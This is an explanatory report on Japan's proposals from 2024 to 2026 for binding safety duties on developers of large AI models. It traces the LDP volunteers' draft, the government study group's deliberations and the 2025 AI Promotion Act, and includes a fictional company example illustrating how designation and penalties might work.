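# Japan's proposals for binding rules on developers of large AI models, 2024–2026

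## Background to Japan's debate on binding rules

Since early 2024, Japanese politicians, officials and their advisers have debated whether the law should impose binding safety duties on companies that develop the largest AI models. In February 2024, lawyers and a scholar working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP, 自民党) drafted a law that would have imposed such duties. The government shelved the idea in 2025, and that May the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a statute that promotes AI and carries no penalties. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined an amendment that would add binding duties and penalties to the 2025 statute, and the government wants to turn the outline into a bill soon, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. It had not yet done so at the start of December 2026.

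### Why a rule might address the developer

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The term had reached Japanese party politics by March 2023, when the LDP (自民党) applied it to large language models in a draft of its *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) and called them a possible trigger of new economic growth.

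A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability yet reached. That level rises as the technology advances, which is awkward for legislators, who need a fixed threshold. Lawmakers abroad have therefore based their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes a "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations upwards, while California and other American states set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to government papers that the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) summarised in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). One of the Japanese government's advisers objected that the necessary computation will fall over time, so the law would also need a test of what a model can do.

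Several parties are usually involved when someone uses a foundation model to do harm, and a legislator can put a duty on any of them. One company trains the model, the same company or another offers it as a service, other businesses build that service into their own products, and a person types a request.

In a paper of 11 November 2026, Japanese officials explained why they would start near the top of this chain. They argued that criminal law and industry statutes already deal with much of what users do, whereas no industry statute covers the companies that supply AI as a service. Two weeks earlier, some of the government's advisers had argued that industry statutes apply close to the moment of use, so nothing governs the stage at which a company develops a model and experiments with it. Starting near the top is also practical, because a safeguard in the model itself reaches every product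 built on that model, while a person planning a cyberattack is unlikely to heed a guideline for users. In a draft outline of 18 November, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun described in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), officials extended this reasoning to businesses that merely embed another company's model. They thought it reasonable for the upstream provider to take the safety measures and urged caution about placing the same duties on the businesses downstream.

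Rules on developers have limits. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every setting in which people will use it, and industry statutes fit many settings better. In *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), Shinnosuke Fukuoka (福岡), a lawyer who later joined the government's expert panel, gives the examples of medical AI, which the state can regulate through pharmaceutical law, and AI in cars, which it can regulate through road vehicle law. A duty on developers also works only if the state can find and reach them. The advisers raised the case of unknown developers releasing open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run. They also worried that a rule Japan could not enforce against companies abroad would burden mainly Japanese firms.

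The 2024 draft concerned developers, while the November 2026 outline concerns providers of services. Both terms cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company that has trained a model without offering it to anyone is a developer and not a provider. In mid-November 2026, officials had yet to work out how to treat each of research, development and provision.

### Hard law, soft law and Japan's starting point

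Hard law consists of rules that the state can legally enforce, while soft law consists of guidelines and commitments that it cannot. Companies may still follow soft law to protect their reputation, because customers ask them to, or to make legislation unnecessary.

The Japanese proposals fall between a detailed statute and a pure guideline because they use co-regulation and indirect penalties. Under co-regulation, the law states duties in general terms, companies or industry bodies write the detailed standards, and the state monitors compliance. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), summarised the 2024 draft as having the government define what companies must do and the private sector determine how. An indirect penalty punishes a company for disobeying an order or an information demand, not for the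 underlying conduct. If a company neglected to test a model for dangerous uses, a direct penalty would allow the state to fine it for the neglect. With an indirect penalty, the state would first have to demand information or order the company to act, and could punish it only if it refused.

The 2024 draft was named the "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". In Japan, a basic law typically sets out the state's principles and policy in an important field, such as education or disaster response, and Fukuoka thinks it natural for such a law to have no penalties. The draft was unusual by that standard, since it would have allowed fines or criminal penalties for companies that breached reporting duties or orders.

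Japan had relied on soft law until then. In 2021, a government study group on AI principles concluded that governance centred on soft law was desirable. In January 2024, the internal affairs and industry ministries published draft guidelines for every business that develops, provides or uses AI, and that April they issued the final version, the AI Guidelines for Business. The guidelines applied far more widely than the LDP group's draft, which left out small models and start-ups, but they were voluntary.

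Japan's main contribution abroad was the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began after their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the results. In October 2023 the G7 published guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a code of conduct based on those principles offers them voluntary guidance. A further text adapted eleven of the principles to everyone who designs, supplies or uses advanced systems, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. In December 2024 the G7 governments agreed on a questionnaire through which companies can report how they apply the code, though no law requires them to answer it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers, and by March 2026 it had published those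 of 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies.

The 2024 draft was closer to these commitments than the contrast between hard and soft law suggests. Atsumi & Sakai observed that the draft's duties matched promises that large AI companies had already made to the American government in 2023. The draft's new element was a way for the Japanese state to check compliance and punish refusal.

### The party, the councils and the safety institute

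The LDP set up its AI project team in January 2023 under Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives. The team, part of the party's headquarters for a digital society, could recommend policy but not bind the government. The February 2024 draft had even less official standing because it was a private proposal from volunteers in one of the team's working groups, not a bill issued by the team. The party's AI and web3 subcommittee, under the same headquarters, has since carried on the work. Through this subcommittee, the LDP (自民党) pressed the government in December 2025 for a much stronger safety institute in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025).

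The government's AI Strategy Council, a council of outside experts, dates from 11 May 2023. It reported to a body on innovation strategy made up of all the ministers and chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. The AI Institutional Study Group (the study group) sat below the council and had the narrower task of considering legislation. White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, say it was formed in July 2024, and Fukuoka says it was launched on 2 August. It met seven times and heard from fifteen researchers, businesses and others, according to *中間とりまとめ 概要*, the summary of the report by the council and the study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会).

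Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both bodies, as the Cabinet Office (内閣府) recorded in *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The study group's deputy chair was Akiko Murakami, who directs the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI).

The government founded J-AISI, a technical body, in February 2024, the same month as the LDP group's draft, on the instruction of then prime minister Fumio Kishida. Britain and the United States had already set up their own institutes. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office (内閣府) lists J-AISI's tasks as research and standards for safety evaluation, methods for carrying out evaluations, and cooperation with its foreign counterparts. None of these tasks involves giving orders to a company. Thirteen government bodies, including the police and the defence ministry, take part in its work.

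The AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister. The government placed a new expert panel under the headquarters. The panel first met on 19 September 2025, again with Matsuo in the chair, according to the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025). In October 2026 the panel gained a working group on legal institutions, which has seven members and is led by George Shishido, also a professor at the University of Tokyo. At least four of the seven had served on the AI Strategy Council or the study group, so the government's move back towards binding duties was not caused by a complete change of advisers.

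### How a party proposal becomes a government bill

Members of the Diet can submit bills, but most of the statutes it passes begin as Cabinet bills. A party with a proposal on a subject like AI therefore has to persuade the government first. It gives its recommendation to ministers, and if they take it up, a ministry or the Cabinet Office usually convenes an expert council, consults the businesses concerned and invites public comment. Officials then draft the bill, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's own legal office, checks the wording against existing law. When the LDP governs, its policy committees approve the bill before the Cabinet does. The bill then goes to the two houses of the Diet.

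The AI Promotion Act followed this route, and the party's idea changed considerably along the way. In April 2024 the LDP's project team urged the government to create a legal framework, limited to the minimum necessary, for AI models with extremely large risks, and named the February draft as a basis (LDP (自民党), *AIホワイトペーパー2024 概要版*, 2024). A team of government officials prepared a discussion paper on AI legislation in May, and the study group took over in the summer. On 26 December 2024 the AI Strategy Council approved the study group's draft report, and the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told his ministers to send a bill to the Diet soon (Jiji Press, *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も*, 2024). By this stage the experts wanted to confine legal regulation to matters companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily. CSIS (2025), a think tank in Washington, said the final report had "a very different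 vision" from that of two Japanese reports published in the first half of 2024.

Drafting of the bill was well advanced before anyone could object to the final report. The public could comment on the draft report until 23 January 2025, and the two bodies issued the final version on 4 February. In January, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) was already explaining the bill to the Legislation Bureau article by article in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025). The Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February.

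The 2026 amendment is still at an early stage of this process. Infobae, in *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), relayed a report that the government plans to hold a public consultation and would then submit the bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session, which normally opens in January. Officials must also work out the details and agree on them with the ruling coalition parties, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV in *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Any of these steps could still change or delay the duties.

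### Timeline

- **February 2024:** Lawyers and a scholar present the 2024 draft to the LDP's AI project team.
- **11 April 2024:** The project team publishes its second white paper, the LDP's (自民党) *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024).
- **July–August 2024:** The study group starts work.
- **4 February 2025:** The AI Strategy Council and the study group issue the Interim Report, *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025).
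- **28 May 2025:** The Diet passes the AI Promotion Act, which takes full effect on 1 September.
- **19 May 2026:** The LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee issues a new white paper, the party's (自民党) *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026).
- **July 2026:** The government revises its AI Basic Plan, the policy programme that the Act requires. It had warned of a growing danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks in a draft dated 19 June, as Jiji Press reported in *ミュトス対策、外国政府と連携＝ＡＩ悪用「危険高まる」*.
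- **27 November 2026:** The expert panel's working group receives the outline of an amendment to the Act.

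## The February 2024 draft law for designated model developers

The 2024 draft was a set of nineteen slides, with no articles or statutory wording. Five volunteers from a working group of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP)'s AI project team wrote it: four lawyers, Keiji Tonomura (殿村桂司), Atsushi Okada (岡田淳), Hayato Maruta (丸田颯人) and Masaharu Koyano (小谷野雅晴), and Naoto Ikegai (生貝直人), a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Its title, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), ends with the word for a rough or preliminary draft. The LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) dates the draft to 16 February. Most of the slides on the law itself give a short provision, followed by the points that the group thought still needed deciding.

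The proposal was private, but some of its authors were close to the government. Okada had sat on the AI Strategy Council since its first month, according to the member list in the council's paper *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). Three of the five authors also took part when the government considered the same question in autumn 2024. The minutes of the study group's fourth meeting list Tonomura and Ikegai as members and Okada as a participant from the council (AI制度研究会, 2024).

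### The group's case for a law

The slides open with a gap in existing law, which dealt with users and particular sectors but not with the companies that developed and supplied the most capable models. Those companies were mainly covered by the Hiroshima AI Process guidelines, and each government had to decide how to make them comply. Japanese officials would point to the same gap again in November 2026.

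The group argued that Europe, the United States and China were all turning to law, while Japan still relied on guidelines. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Since August 2023, China had required safety assessments from companies whose generative models could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The American example was weaker. As the group acknowledged, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies. The group also cited a rule, with criminal penalties for breaches, that the Commerce Department had only proposed on 29 January 2024. It would have placed the reporting duty on companies that rent out computing power, not on model developers.

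The group then described two things that could go wrong if Japan alone had no such law. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process and similar frameworks develops a frontier model, and services built on it spread in Japan. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, or about how the company manages information, so officials struggle even to assess the risk. The group thought this could become a serious threat to Japan's economic security.

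In the other scenario, a large American or European developer normally follows the Hiroshima principles and voluntarily gives the Japanese government some information. When something goes wrong, the developer responds first to the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it, and gives them a detailed account. Japanese officials receive less information, and later, and the harm in Japan may spread in the meantime.

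A Japanese law would probably have more effect on the Western developer than on the outsider. A company that sells openly to Japanese customers has something to lose if it ignores a legal demand from the Japanese government. A company that has never dealt with that government could ignore a designation as easily as it ignored the voluntary principles, and the group did not propose a power to block its service. The outsider scenario is a good reason to want information about foreign models, but this law is less likely to obtain it from such a company.

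The Western scenario depended on a forecast about foreign law. Hiroki Habuka recalls in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that in early 2024 major new rules seemed imminent across the developed economies. The United States passed no federal AI law that year, and President Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his second term. The scenario still holds in a narrower form, because the European Act became law and California and other American states have adopted rules for the largest models.

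A case close to the outsider scenario arose in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention. Habuka reports that the Japanese government warned its ministries that data acquired by DeepSeek was stored on servers in China and subject to Chinese law. The government placed no specific restriction on private companies, many of which were already building their own versions of the model from its published weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights can test how a model behaves without asking its developer, so the government could learn more than in the scenario, although published weights reveal little about the training data or the company's security. The draft law might also have missed DeepSeek because it selected developers by scale, and Habuka describes the company's model as small.

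### Designation and the seven duties

The draft law combined measures to promote AI with binding rules for designated developers. To promote AI, the state would form partnerships with industry, subsidise research, train and attract specialists, and strengthen J-AISI. It would designate developers by the scale and purpose of their foundation models, and other companies would have no duty to meet the safety requirements. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute noted that, unlike the European rules, the proposal did not envisage an immediate ban on a model or service because of its content.

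The draft law would have required designated developers to set up arrangements for doing seven things. The duty concerned the company's organisation, so under that wording a developer with proper testing would not have broken the law merely because a criminal later misused its model.

The group took the seven duties from eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the US government. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) dates these commitments to July 2023, and the group counted fifteen companies that had made them by February 2024. One slide compares the two lists, roughly as follows.

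| American commitment | Duty in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Red-team models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, such as biological and cyber threats | Verify the safety of AI in particularly high-risk areas, in-house and externally, by red-teaming or similar means |
| Work towards sharing information with companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Share risk information between companies and the government |
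| Invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights | Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights |
| Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws | Detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties |
| Develop mechanisms, such as watermarks, that show whether sound or images come from AI | Adopt a mechanism that tells users about the use of generative AI |
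| Publish capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on fairness and bias | Publish capabilities, limits and similar information |
| Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and privacy | Promote research on social risks |
| Develop frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges | None |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm people could do with it. The security duty matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

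The group gave no reason for leaving out the eighth commitment. It would have been awkward to enforce, since an official could hardly penalise a company for failing to solve a major problem. The draft still included the aim in its promotional half, which gave the state the task of encouraging the use of AI to solve social problems.

Some of the differences in wording would have mattered in practice. The Americans wanted a way to tell whether a recording or picture came from AI, and a watermark can stay with a file when people share it. The Japanese duty to notify users would also have covered text, but it might not have helped a person who receives a call in a cloned voice and has never used the service that produced it. The Japanese security duty also dropped the reference to insiders.

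The duty on vulnerabilities appears in two forms. In the list of duties, it is to have third parties detect and report vulnerabilities, while in the comparison it is to promote such detection and reporting. A company could satisfy the second, milder version by inviting outsiders to report flaws and rewarding those who do. The stronger version could mean compulsory outside inspection. In its *Recommendations on the Draft Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI* (2024), the software industry association BSA feared that the government might read the duty this way.

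The American companies had voluntarily promised to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" certain research. The group turned these promises into legal duties without making them much more exact. Vagueness matters more in a law than in a voluntary pledge. An official can check whether a company has had its model tested, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company has done enough research on social risks.

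### Private standards and state supervision

Under the draft's co-regulation, companies or their associations would have decided matters such as how often and on what scale to red-team a model, and how strong the security should be. Atsumi & Sakai explain that the aim was to keep up with the technology.

The group modelled this division of labour on the EU's harmonised standards. The AI Act sets abstract requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies. The Japanese version was looser, because each company could write and publish its own standards or code of conduct, or an industry association could do so, and the slides contain no step at which the state approves them.

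The group left this for further discussion. It asked whether Japan should let private organisations set the standards, as Europe does, and whether it needed codes of conduct discussed with other interested parties. It cited the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, under which the European Commission invites such parties to draw up codes. It also asked whether private bodies should certify companies.

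The group based its proposal for supervision on Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms. Under that law, the industry ministry designates the largest online marketplaces and app stores, receives an annual report from each, and publishes its assessment. Under the 2024 draft, a designated developer would similarly report regularly on its compliance to the state or to a third-party body such as J-AISI. The state and private participants would review the report, and the state could ask AI businesses, users and others for their views. The state would then publish its assessment and could, in certain cases, ask the developer to correct any problems.

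Publication puts some pressure on a company even without a fine, because business customers may hesitate to buy from a developer with a poor assessment. The group also wanted the state to be able to demand information and inspect a developer's premises if the developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred. Breaches could lead to criminal penalties or to surcharges, which an authority can impose without a criminal trial. A private body that had certified the company could suspend or withdraw the certificate.

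### One company's path from designation to penalty

A concrete case makes the group's open questions easier to judge. Suppose a fictional Toronto company, Corvane, has trained a large general-purpose model. Corvane has no office in Japan, but a Japanese software company pays it for access to the model and has built a popular office assistant on it.

Officials must first decide whether the model is large enough. The group suggested parameters and training data as possible measures of scale, and it asked whether the law should also consider if a model is general-purpose. If Corvane trained a fairly small model on an unusually large amount of data, the model would pass the test for training data but fail the one for parameters. Lawmakers abroad have since preferred to measure the amount of computation used in training, which was not among the group's examples.

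Officials need figures that Corvane does not publish, whichever measure they use. The platform law avoids much of this difficulty because it identifies large platforms by their sales in Japan, which are easier to establish. The group left open whether developers should have to notify the state or whether the state should designate them on its own initiative. It also had not decided whether to penalize companies that failed to notify, as Corvane might. Nor had it decided whether to let officials investigate companies that had no duties under the law yet, a power they would need if the state designated companies itself.

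This gap is more serious than it looks on the slide, because the draft's power to demand information applies only to developers that the state has already designated. Without a duty on developers to notify it or a separate power to investigate, the state might be unable to find out whom to designate. This would be most likely in the outsider scenario, where the state starts with no information.

Corvane is in Toronto, which raises the question of whether the law would apply to it. The group considered limiting the law to models used in services that companies offer in Japan, which would cover Corvane because of the office assistant. If Corvane had instead published its weights, the software company could have altered and run the model without contacting Corvane. The draft does not specify whether Corvane, the software company or both would then count as the developer. The group also listed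 as unsettled whether it was necessary and acceptable to regulate developers of foundation models at all.

Suppose the state designates Corvane. The company must then arrange safety testing in particularly high-risk areas, which the draft does not define. Corvane writes its own standard, which requires one week of red-teaming before each release, while a competitor commits to three months. Both companies have published a standard, as the draft requires, but officials cannot tell from the draft whether one week is enough.

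Corvane then sends in its report. The group left open how often a company must report and whether it should also have to disclose its compliance to the public. Customers and researchers could check a public report against their own experience of the model, but a frank account of weaknesses that Corvane has not yet fixed would also help attackers. A report that only officials read can be franker, but outsiders then have to trust the officials' summary.

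The reviewers find that Corvane has used no outside testers. The state asks the company to correct this, and it declines. A few weeks later, criminals use the office assistant to prepare a cyberattack on a Japanese hospital. The draft allows the state to demand information and carry out an inspection after an incident, though it does not define "incident". Japanese officials would need Canada's consent to inspect an office in Toronto, so in practice they would have to rely on written demands.

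If Corvane refuses to answer, a penalty for breaching its reporting duties seems possible. If it answers fully and admits that it never arranged any outside testing, the slides are inconsistent about whether it could be penalized. The slide on penalties provides for surcharges and criminal penalties when a company breaches its reporting duty or an order. Under that wording, Corvane would not be penalized, because it has reported honestly and has not yet disobeyed an order. The summary at the end applies the same penalties to breaches of "duties and orders", with no mention of reporting, so Corvane could be penalized for the missing tests themselves.

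Atsumi & Sakai adopted the narrower reading, which would make the penalties indirect, like those in the November 2026 outline. The draft allows the state to request a correction and allows penalties for disobeying an order, but even on this reading it does not explain when a request becomes an order.

The draft also left open the amount of any fine and the cases that would justify a criminal penalty. The group listed the European maximum fine beside its own proposal and noted only that Japan would consider the amounts later. A company like Corvane might choose to pay a fine that was smaller than the cost of outside testing, or withdraw its model from Japan if the fine were very large.

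### How the press presented the plan

News of the plan appeared a day before the date on the group's document. The Japanese business daily Nikkei first reported it on Thursday, 15 February, according to VOI's *The Japanese Ruling Party Will Propose Generative AI Technology Regulations In 2024*. Sugiyama and Komiya relayed the report for Reuters in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*. They wrote that the ruling party would propose that the government introduce a law on generative AI within the year, and that the project team would draft preliminary rules, including penalties, for foundation model developers such as OpenAI to address disinformation and rights infringement.

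That was a fair guide to the direction of policy, since the project team called for legislation in April, but it made the plan sound firmer than the slides do. The group wrote as volunteers, named no company as a candidate for designation and left the starting date to be decided later. Other outlets went further. Verdict, a business technology site, reported a goal of implementation by 2024, and Digital Watch called the effort comprehensive in its headline, *Japan joins global AI regulation race with comprehensive 2024 legislative push*, although the binding duties would have applied to only a few developers.

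The emphasis on disinformation fits the draft poorly. The group wanted to protect people's rights, but none of the draft's seven duties would have required a company to prevent or remove false content. The closest was the duty to tell users about the use of generative AI. The party's April white paper dealt with false information separately and promised measures by the end of that summer. A later summary, Digital Watch's *Japan considers legally binding regulations for large-scale AI systems to tackle disinformation*, still tied the regulations to disinformation in its headline. It described designation, reporting, fines and inspections accurately, but assigned the duty to test to companies that use AI in high-risk areas. Under the draft, a hospital or bank that only used someone else's model would have had no such duty.

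## How the government study group handled the question, 2024–2025

After February 2024 the party, and then the government, kept the idea of a law on AI but dropped the parts of the 2024 draft that would have bound large developers. By the end of the year, they had removed designation, fixed duties, inspections and penalties, but kept a legal basis for asking companies to cooperate.

### The party's white paper

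In its white paper of April 2024, eight weeks after the volunteers presented their draft, the LDP (自民党) project team made voluntary action the basis of Japan's policy. Businesses would assess and reduce their own risks under the AI Guidelines for Business, because the team feared that rigid rules would fall behind fast-moving technology. The government would add binding law where the size of a risk and developments abroad made it necessary.

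The team was slightly inconsistent about how firmly it wanted that law. In the opening chapter, it wrote that Japan needed to consider a "minimum necessary" legal response to AI with extremely large risks. In the chapter on safety, it went further, saying that minimum legal duties on safety and transparency were necessary when developing AI that could threaten the public. In its formal recommendation, the firmest of the three statements, it told the government to put a legal framework in place and to draw on the thinking behind the February draft.

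None of these passages singled out frontier developers by name or size. The February group had proposed scale and purpose as criteria, but the party referred only to the size of the risk. It set no threshold and gave no example of a model that would qualify. It left the government to decide whom the framework should cover and which duties it should include, taking into account foreign law and the Hiroshima AI Process.

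The team did not recommend penalties either. They appear only in an annex, where the party reprinted the draft's one-page outline without endorsing them. In that version, the penalties covered breaches of duties as well as of orders.

The team wanted Japan to become the most AI-friendly country in the world, and it saw regulation as compatible with that aim because it thought people would use and develop AI more readily if they felt safe. At a session on 7 March, it had also heard from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, and Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of the AI Strategy Council, about government policy for the most capable models. However, the phrase "minimum necessary" limited how far a law could go but did not specify what it had to contain, so the government could later leave out the designation of developers and still say that it had kept regulation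 to the minimum.

### The AI Strategy Council's papers of May 2024

On 22 May the AI Strategy Council discussed the Cabinet Office (内閣府) officials' paper on AI legislation. It had a separate heading for developers of AI with a large impact and high risk, and others for high-risk providers and users, AI that people were likely to misuse, false information, and intellectual property. Like the party, the officials said that safeguards and innovation were compatible, and they argued that innovation needed suitable "guardrails".

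In slides on the same subject, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) compared Japan with the European Union and the United States, which were both combining hard and soft law. It noted that the US government had used existing statutes, mainly for national security, to seek reports from companies developing large general-purpose models. It also suggested that the Japanese government might consider ways to correct or remove AI that people were highly likely to misuse.

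The Council decided that work on regulation should begin as early as that summer. Jiji Press reported that the main candidates for regulation were developers of generative AI with serious harmful effects or dangers. The aim was to prevent the development of generative AI that could lead to human rights abuses, weapons production, crime or terrorism. For providers and users, officials would first consider whether industry laws were enough, such as those for medical devices and self-driving cars. Guidelines would cover everyone whose AI posed little danger.

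This was the closest the government came in 2024 to the February draft, but it had agreed only to study regulation and was vague about which companies it had in mind. The members who commented on the paper supported it. According to the minutes of the Council, AI戦略会議 (2024), one of them expected some criticism, mostly because people were arguing about regulation in the abstract. The member thought the debate would become constructive once someone specified what counted as high risk and which legal rules would suit it. Another member did not want companies to operate in a legal grey area.

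At the same meeting, a member also said that officials would need more specialist knowledge as policy became more specific. Without it, the member said, they risked regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator. The danger is greater with frontier models than with most products, because the companies that build them hold much of the relevant knowledge.

### Who sat on the study group

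Under its founding paper from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), the study group was to consider what legal and other arrangements Japan should have for AI, taking the May paper into account. It would normally meet in private. The chair would publish minutes or another account of the discussions, but could withhold all or part of it.

The group had fourteen members. Five came from companies or industry bodies: Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT, the Japan Deep Learning Association, the Software Association of Japan, and the business federation Keidanren, whose representative worked for the electronics company NEC. One, Yuka Kakinuma, came from an association of consumer advisers. The other eight were academics, lawyers and the director of J-AISI.

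Tonomura, Ikegai and Okada, who helped write the 2024 draft, were well placed to explain it, since Tonomura and Ikegai were in the study group and Okada was on the Council. But Tonomura and Ikegai were only two of the group's fourteen members and could not win its support for the proposal on their own.

### The first meeting

The study group first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the Council, at the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Kishida said the meeting in effect began the debate on AI legislation, including whether Japan needed any. He set out four principles. The regulatory system should reconcile safety with innovation, be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, and work alongside international rules. The government should also buy and use AI properly.

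The ministers left after forty minutes, and the members continued without them. *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records both parts but does not name the member who made each remark.

One member proposed a milder version of the February draft. Developers of AI models would report to the state regularly on how they managed risk and whenever a serious incident occurred, and the state would monitor them continuously. The member called this co-regulation and considered existing statutes, product standards and the voluntary guidelines enough for providers and users. The proposal kept the draft's reporting and supervision but contained no duty to test models or protect their weights and did not mention penalties. The same member thought Japan should be sparing with new legislation for the time being.

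Another member had explained the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies and said their attention moved to another subject when they heard that breaches carried no penalty. The member conceded that the major companies did follow soft law, but argued that Japan also needed a way to compel them to provide information, and that developers of general-purpose AI should have to examine its risks and be open about them. This is one person's impression, and the minutes do not identify the companies, but it supports the February group's fear that foreign developers would give Japan less attention than governments with legal powers.

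Several members favoured some legal preparation without saying exactly what it should require. One suggested starting small, with a legal foundation that the state could build on if unforeseen risks appeared, so that Japan could act in an emergency and monitor foreign companies. Another wanted the group to look closely at intermediate measures, such as a duty to be audited by a suitable body when necessary. This member named highly capable general-purpose systems and systems built for malicious purposes as the two kinds of AI with large risks and effects.

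The main objection was economic. One member argued that companies would lose their reason to develop AI in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's. This argument is stronger for Japanese companies deciding where to develop AI than for a company like OpenAI, which would be bound by Japan's rules because it sold its services in Japan, wherever it had trained the model. The member did not oppose all rules, and thought national security and cybersecurity might be a realistic basis for agreement. For dangers that nobody could yet predict, the member suggested a law that would expire after a fixed period or one that the Diet would have to review.

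Members also raised practical doubts. One urged caution about using training computation to define which companies would be regulated. Another pointed out that AI changes much faster than the products usually certified, so a safety certificate might be valid only briefly. A third wanted to keep regulation to a minimum and said that false information and fraud were not unique to AI, while accepting that AI made them easier.

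The members disagreed less than the labels "for" and "against" suggest. Those who wanted duties on developers mostly meant duties to report and to be open about risks, and the doubters could imagine rules for a few grave dangers. The minutes contain no call for the draft's designation procedure or criminal penalties, even though three of the draft's authors were present.

### The fifteen witnesses

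The group heard its fifteen witnesses at three meetings, which the Interim Report lists.

| Meeting | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 23 August 2024 | George Shishido of the University of Tokyo; the education company Benesse; the city of Kobe; the research network AI Japan; a lawyer in private practice |
| 10 September 2024 | The AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks; the delivery company Yamato Transport; a Japanese committee on international AI standards |
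| 12 September 2024 | Google; Microsoft Japan; Meta; Osamu Sudo of Chuo University; NTT; Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation |

Nine of the fifteen witnesses were companies, and several of these mainly used AI or built services on it. Benesse, for example, offered schoolchildren a homework assistant based on another company's system. Google, Microsoft and Meta were the only large foreign developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a witness, although OpenAI had spoken to the LDP's project team a week before the volunteers presented their draft. The study group therefore heard a good deal about how a law might affect Japanese businesses, but less from the companies that a law on frontier models would most likely have covered.

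The list also has no organisation of authors, artists or other people whose work developers use to train models. Copyright was not part of the group's task because other government bodies were dealing with it, but many members of the public later objected to this absence.

### A draft report in December

Matsuo had expected an interim report in the autumn, but the group held no listed meeting between 12 September and 26 December. By then Ishiba had replaced Kishida as prime minister, and Taira, from the LDP's project team, was digital minister.

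On 26 December the study group discussed a draft report and then joined the Council for half an hour to approve it. The draft proposed neither designating developers nor imposing penalties. The secretariat had compiled the text, and any comments members gave it during the autumn came outside the listed meetings, so it is hard to tell from the published record when designation was dropped or who wanted it dropped.

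None of the five members who spoke at the joint session asked for duties on the developers of the largest models, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). One welcomed the draft's consideration for business. Another thought its approach was the best available for now, with existing laws dealing with most risks and a new AI law filling the gaps. The strongest call for regulation came from a member who was worried about consumers and wanted strict rules against fraud.

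Matsuo's summary grouped large general-purpose AI with every other kind of AI. The state would issue guidelines for all of them based on the Hiroshima AI Process and encourage companies to follow them. It also needed to investigate malicious cases and keep track of what the main AI companies were doing. Matsuo rejected the idea that Japan had simply chosen soft law over hard law, because the government would gain some power to investigate and would have to ask companies for information. Ishiba accepted this plan, and his instructions for the bill included gathering information from AI developers.

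### The reasoning of the Interim Report

The final report followed on 4 February 2025. The Interim Report by the Council and the study group began with Japan's existing laws, listing fourteen risks of AI and matching them with statutes. The criminal code, for instance, dealt with computer viruses, and people had already used generative AI to write a virus, to fake pornographic videos of celebrities and to cheat victims out of money with an invented female character. These three cases show that Japan could punish people after they misused AI, but not that it could make a developer test a model before release, which was the gap the February group had wanted to close.

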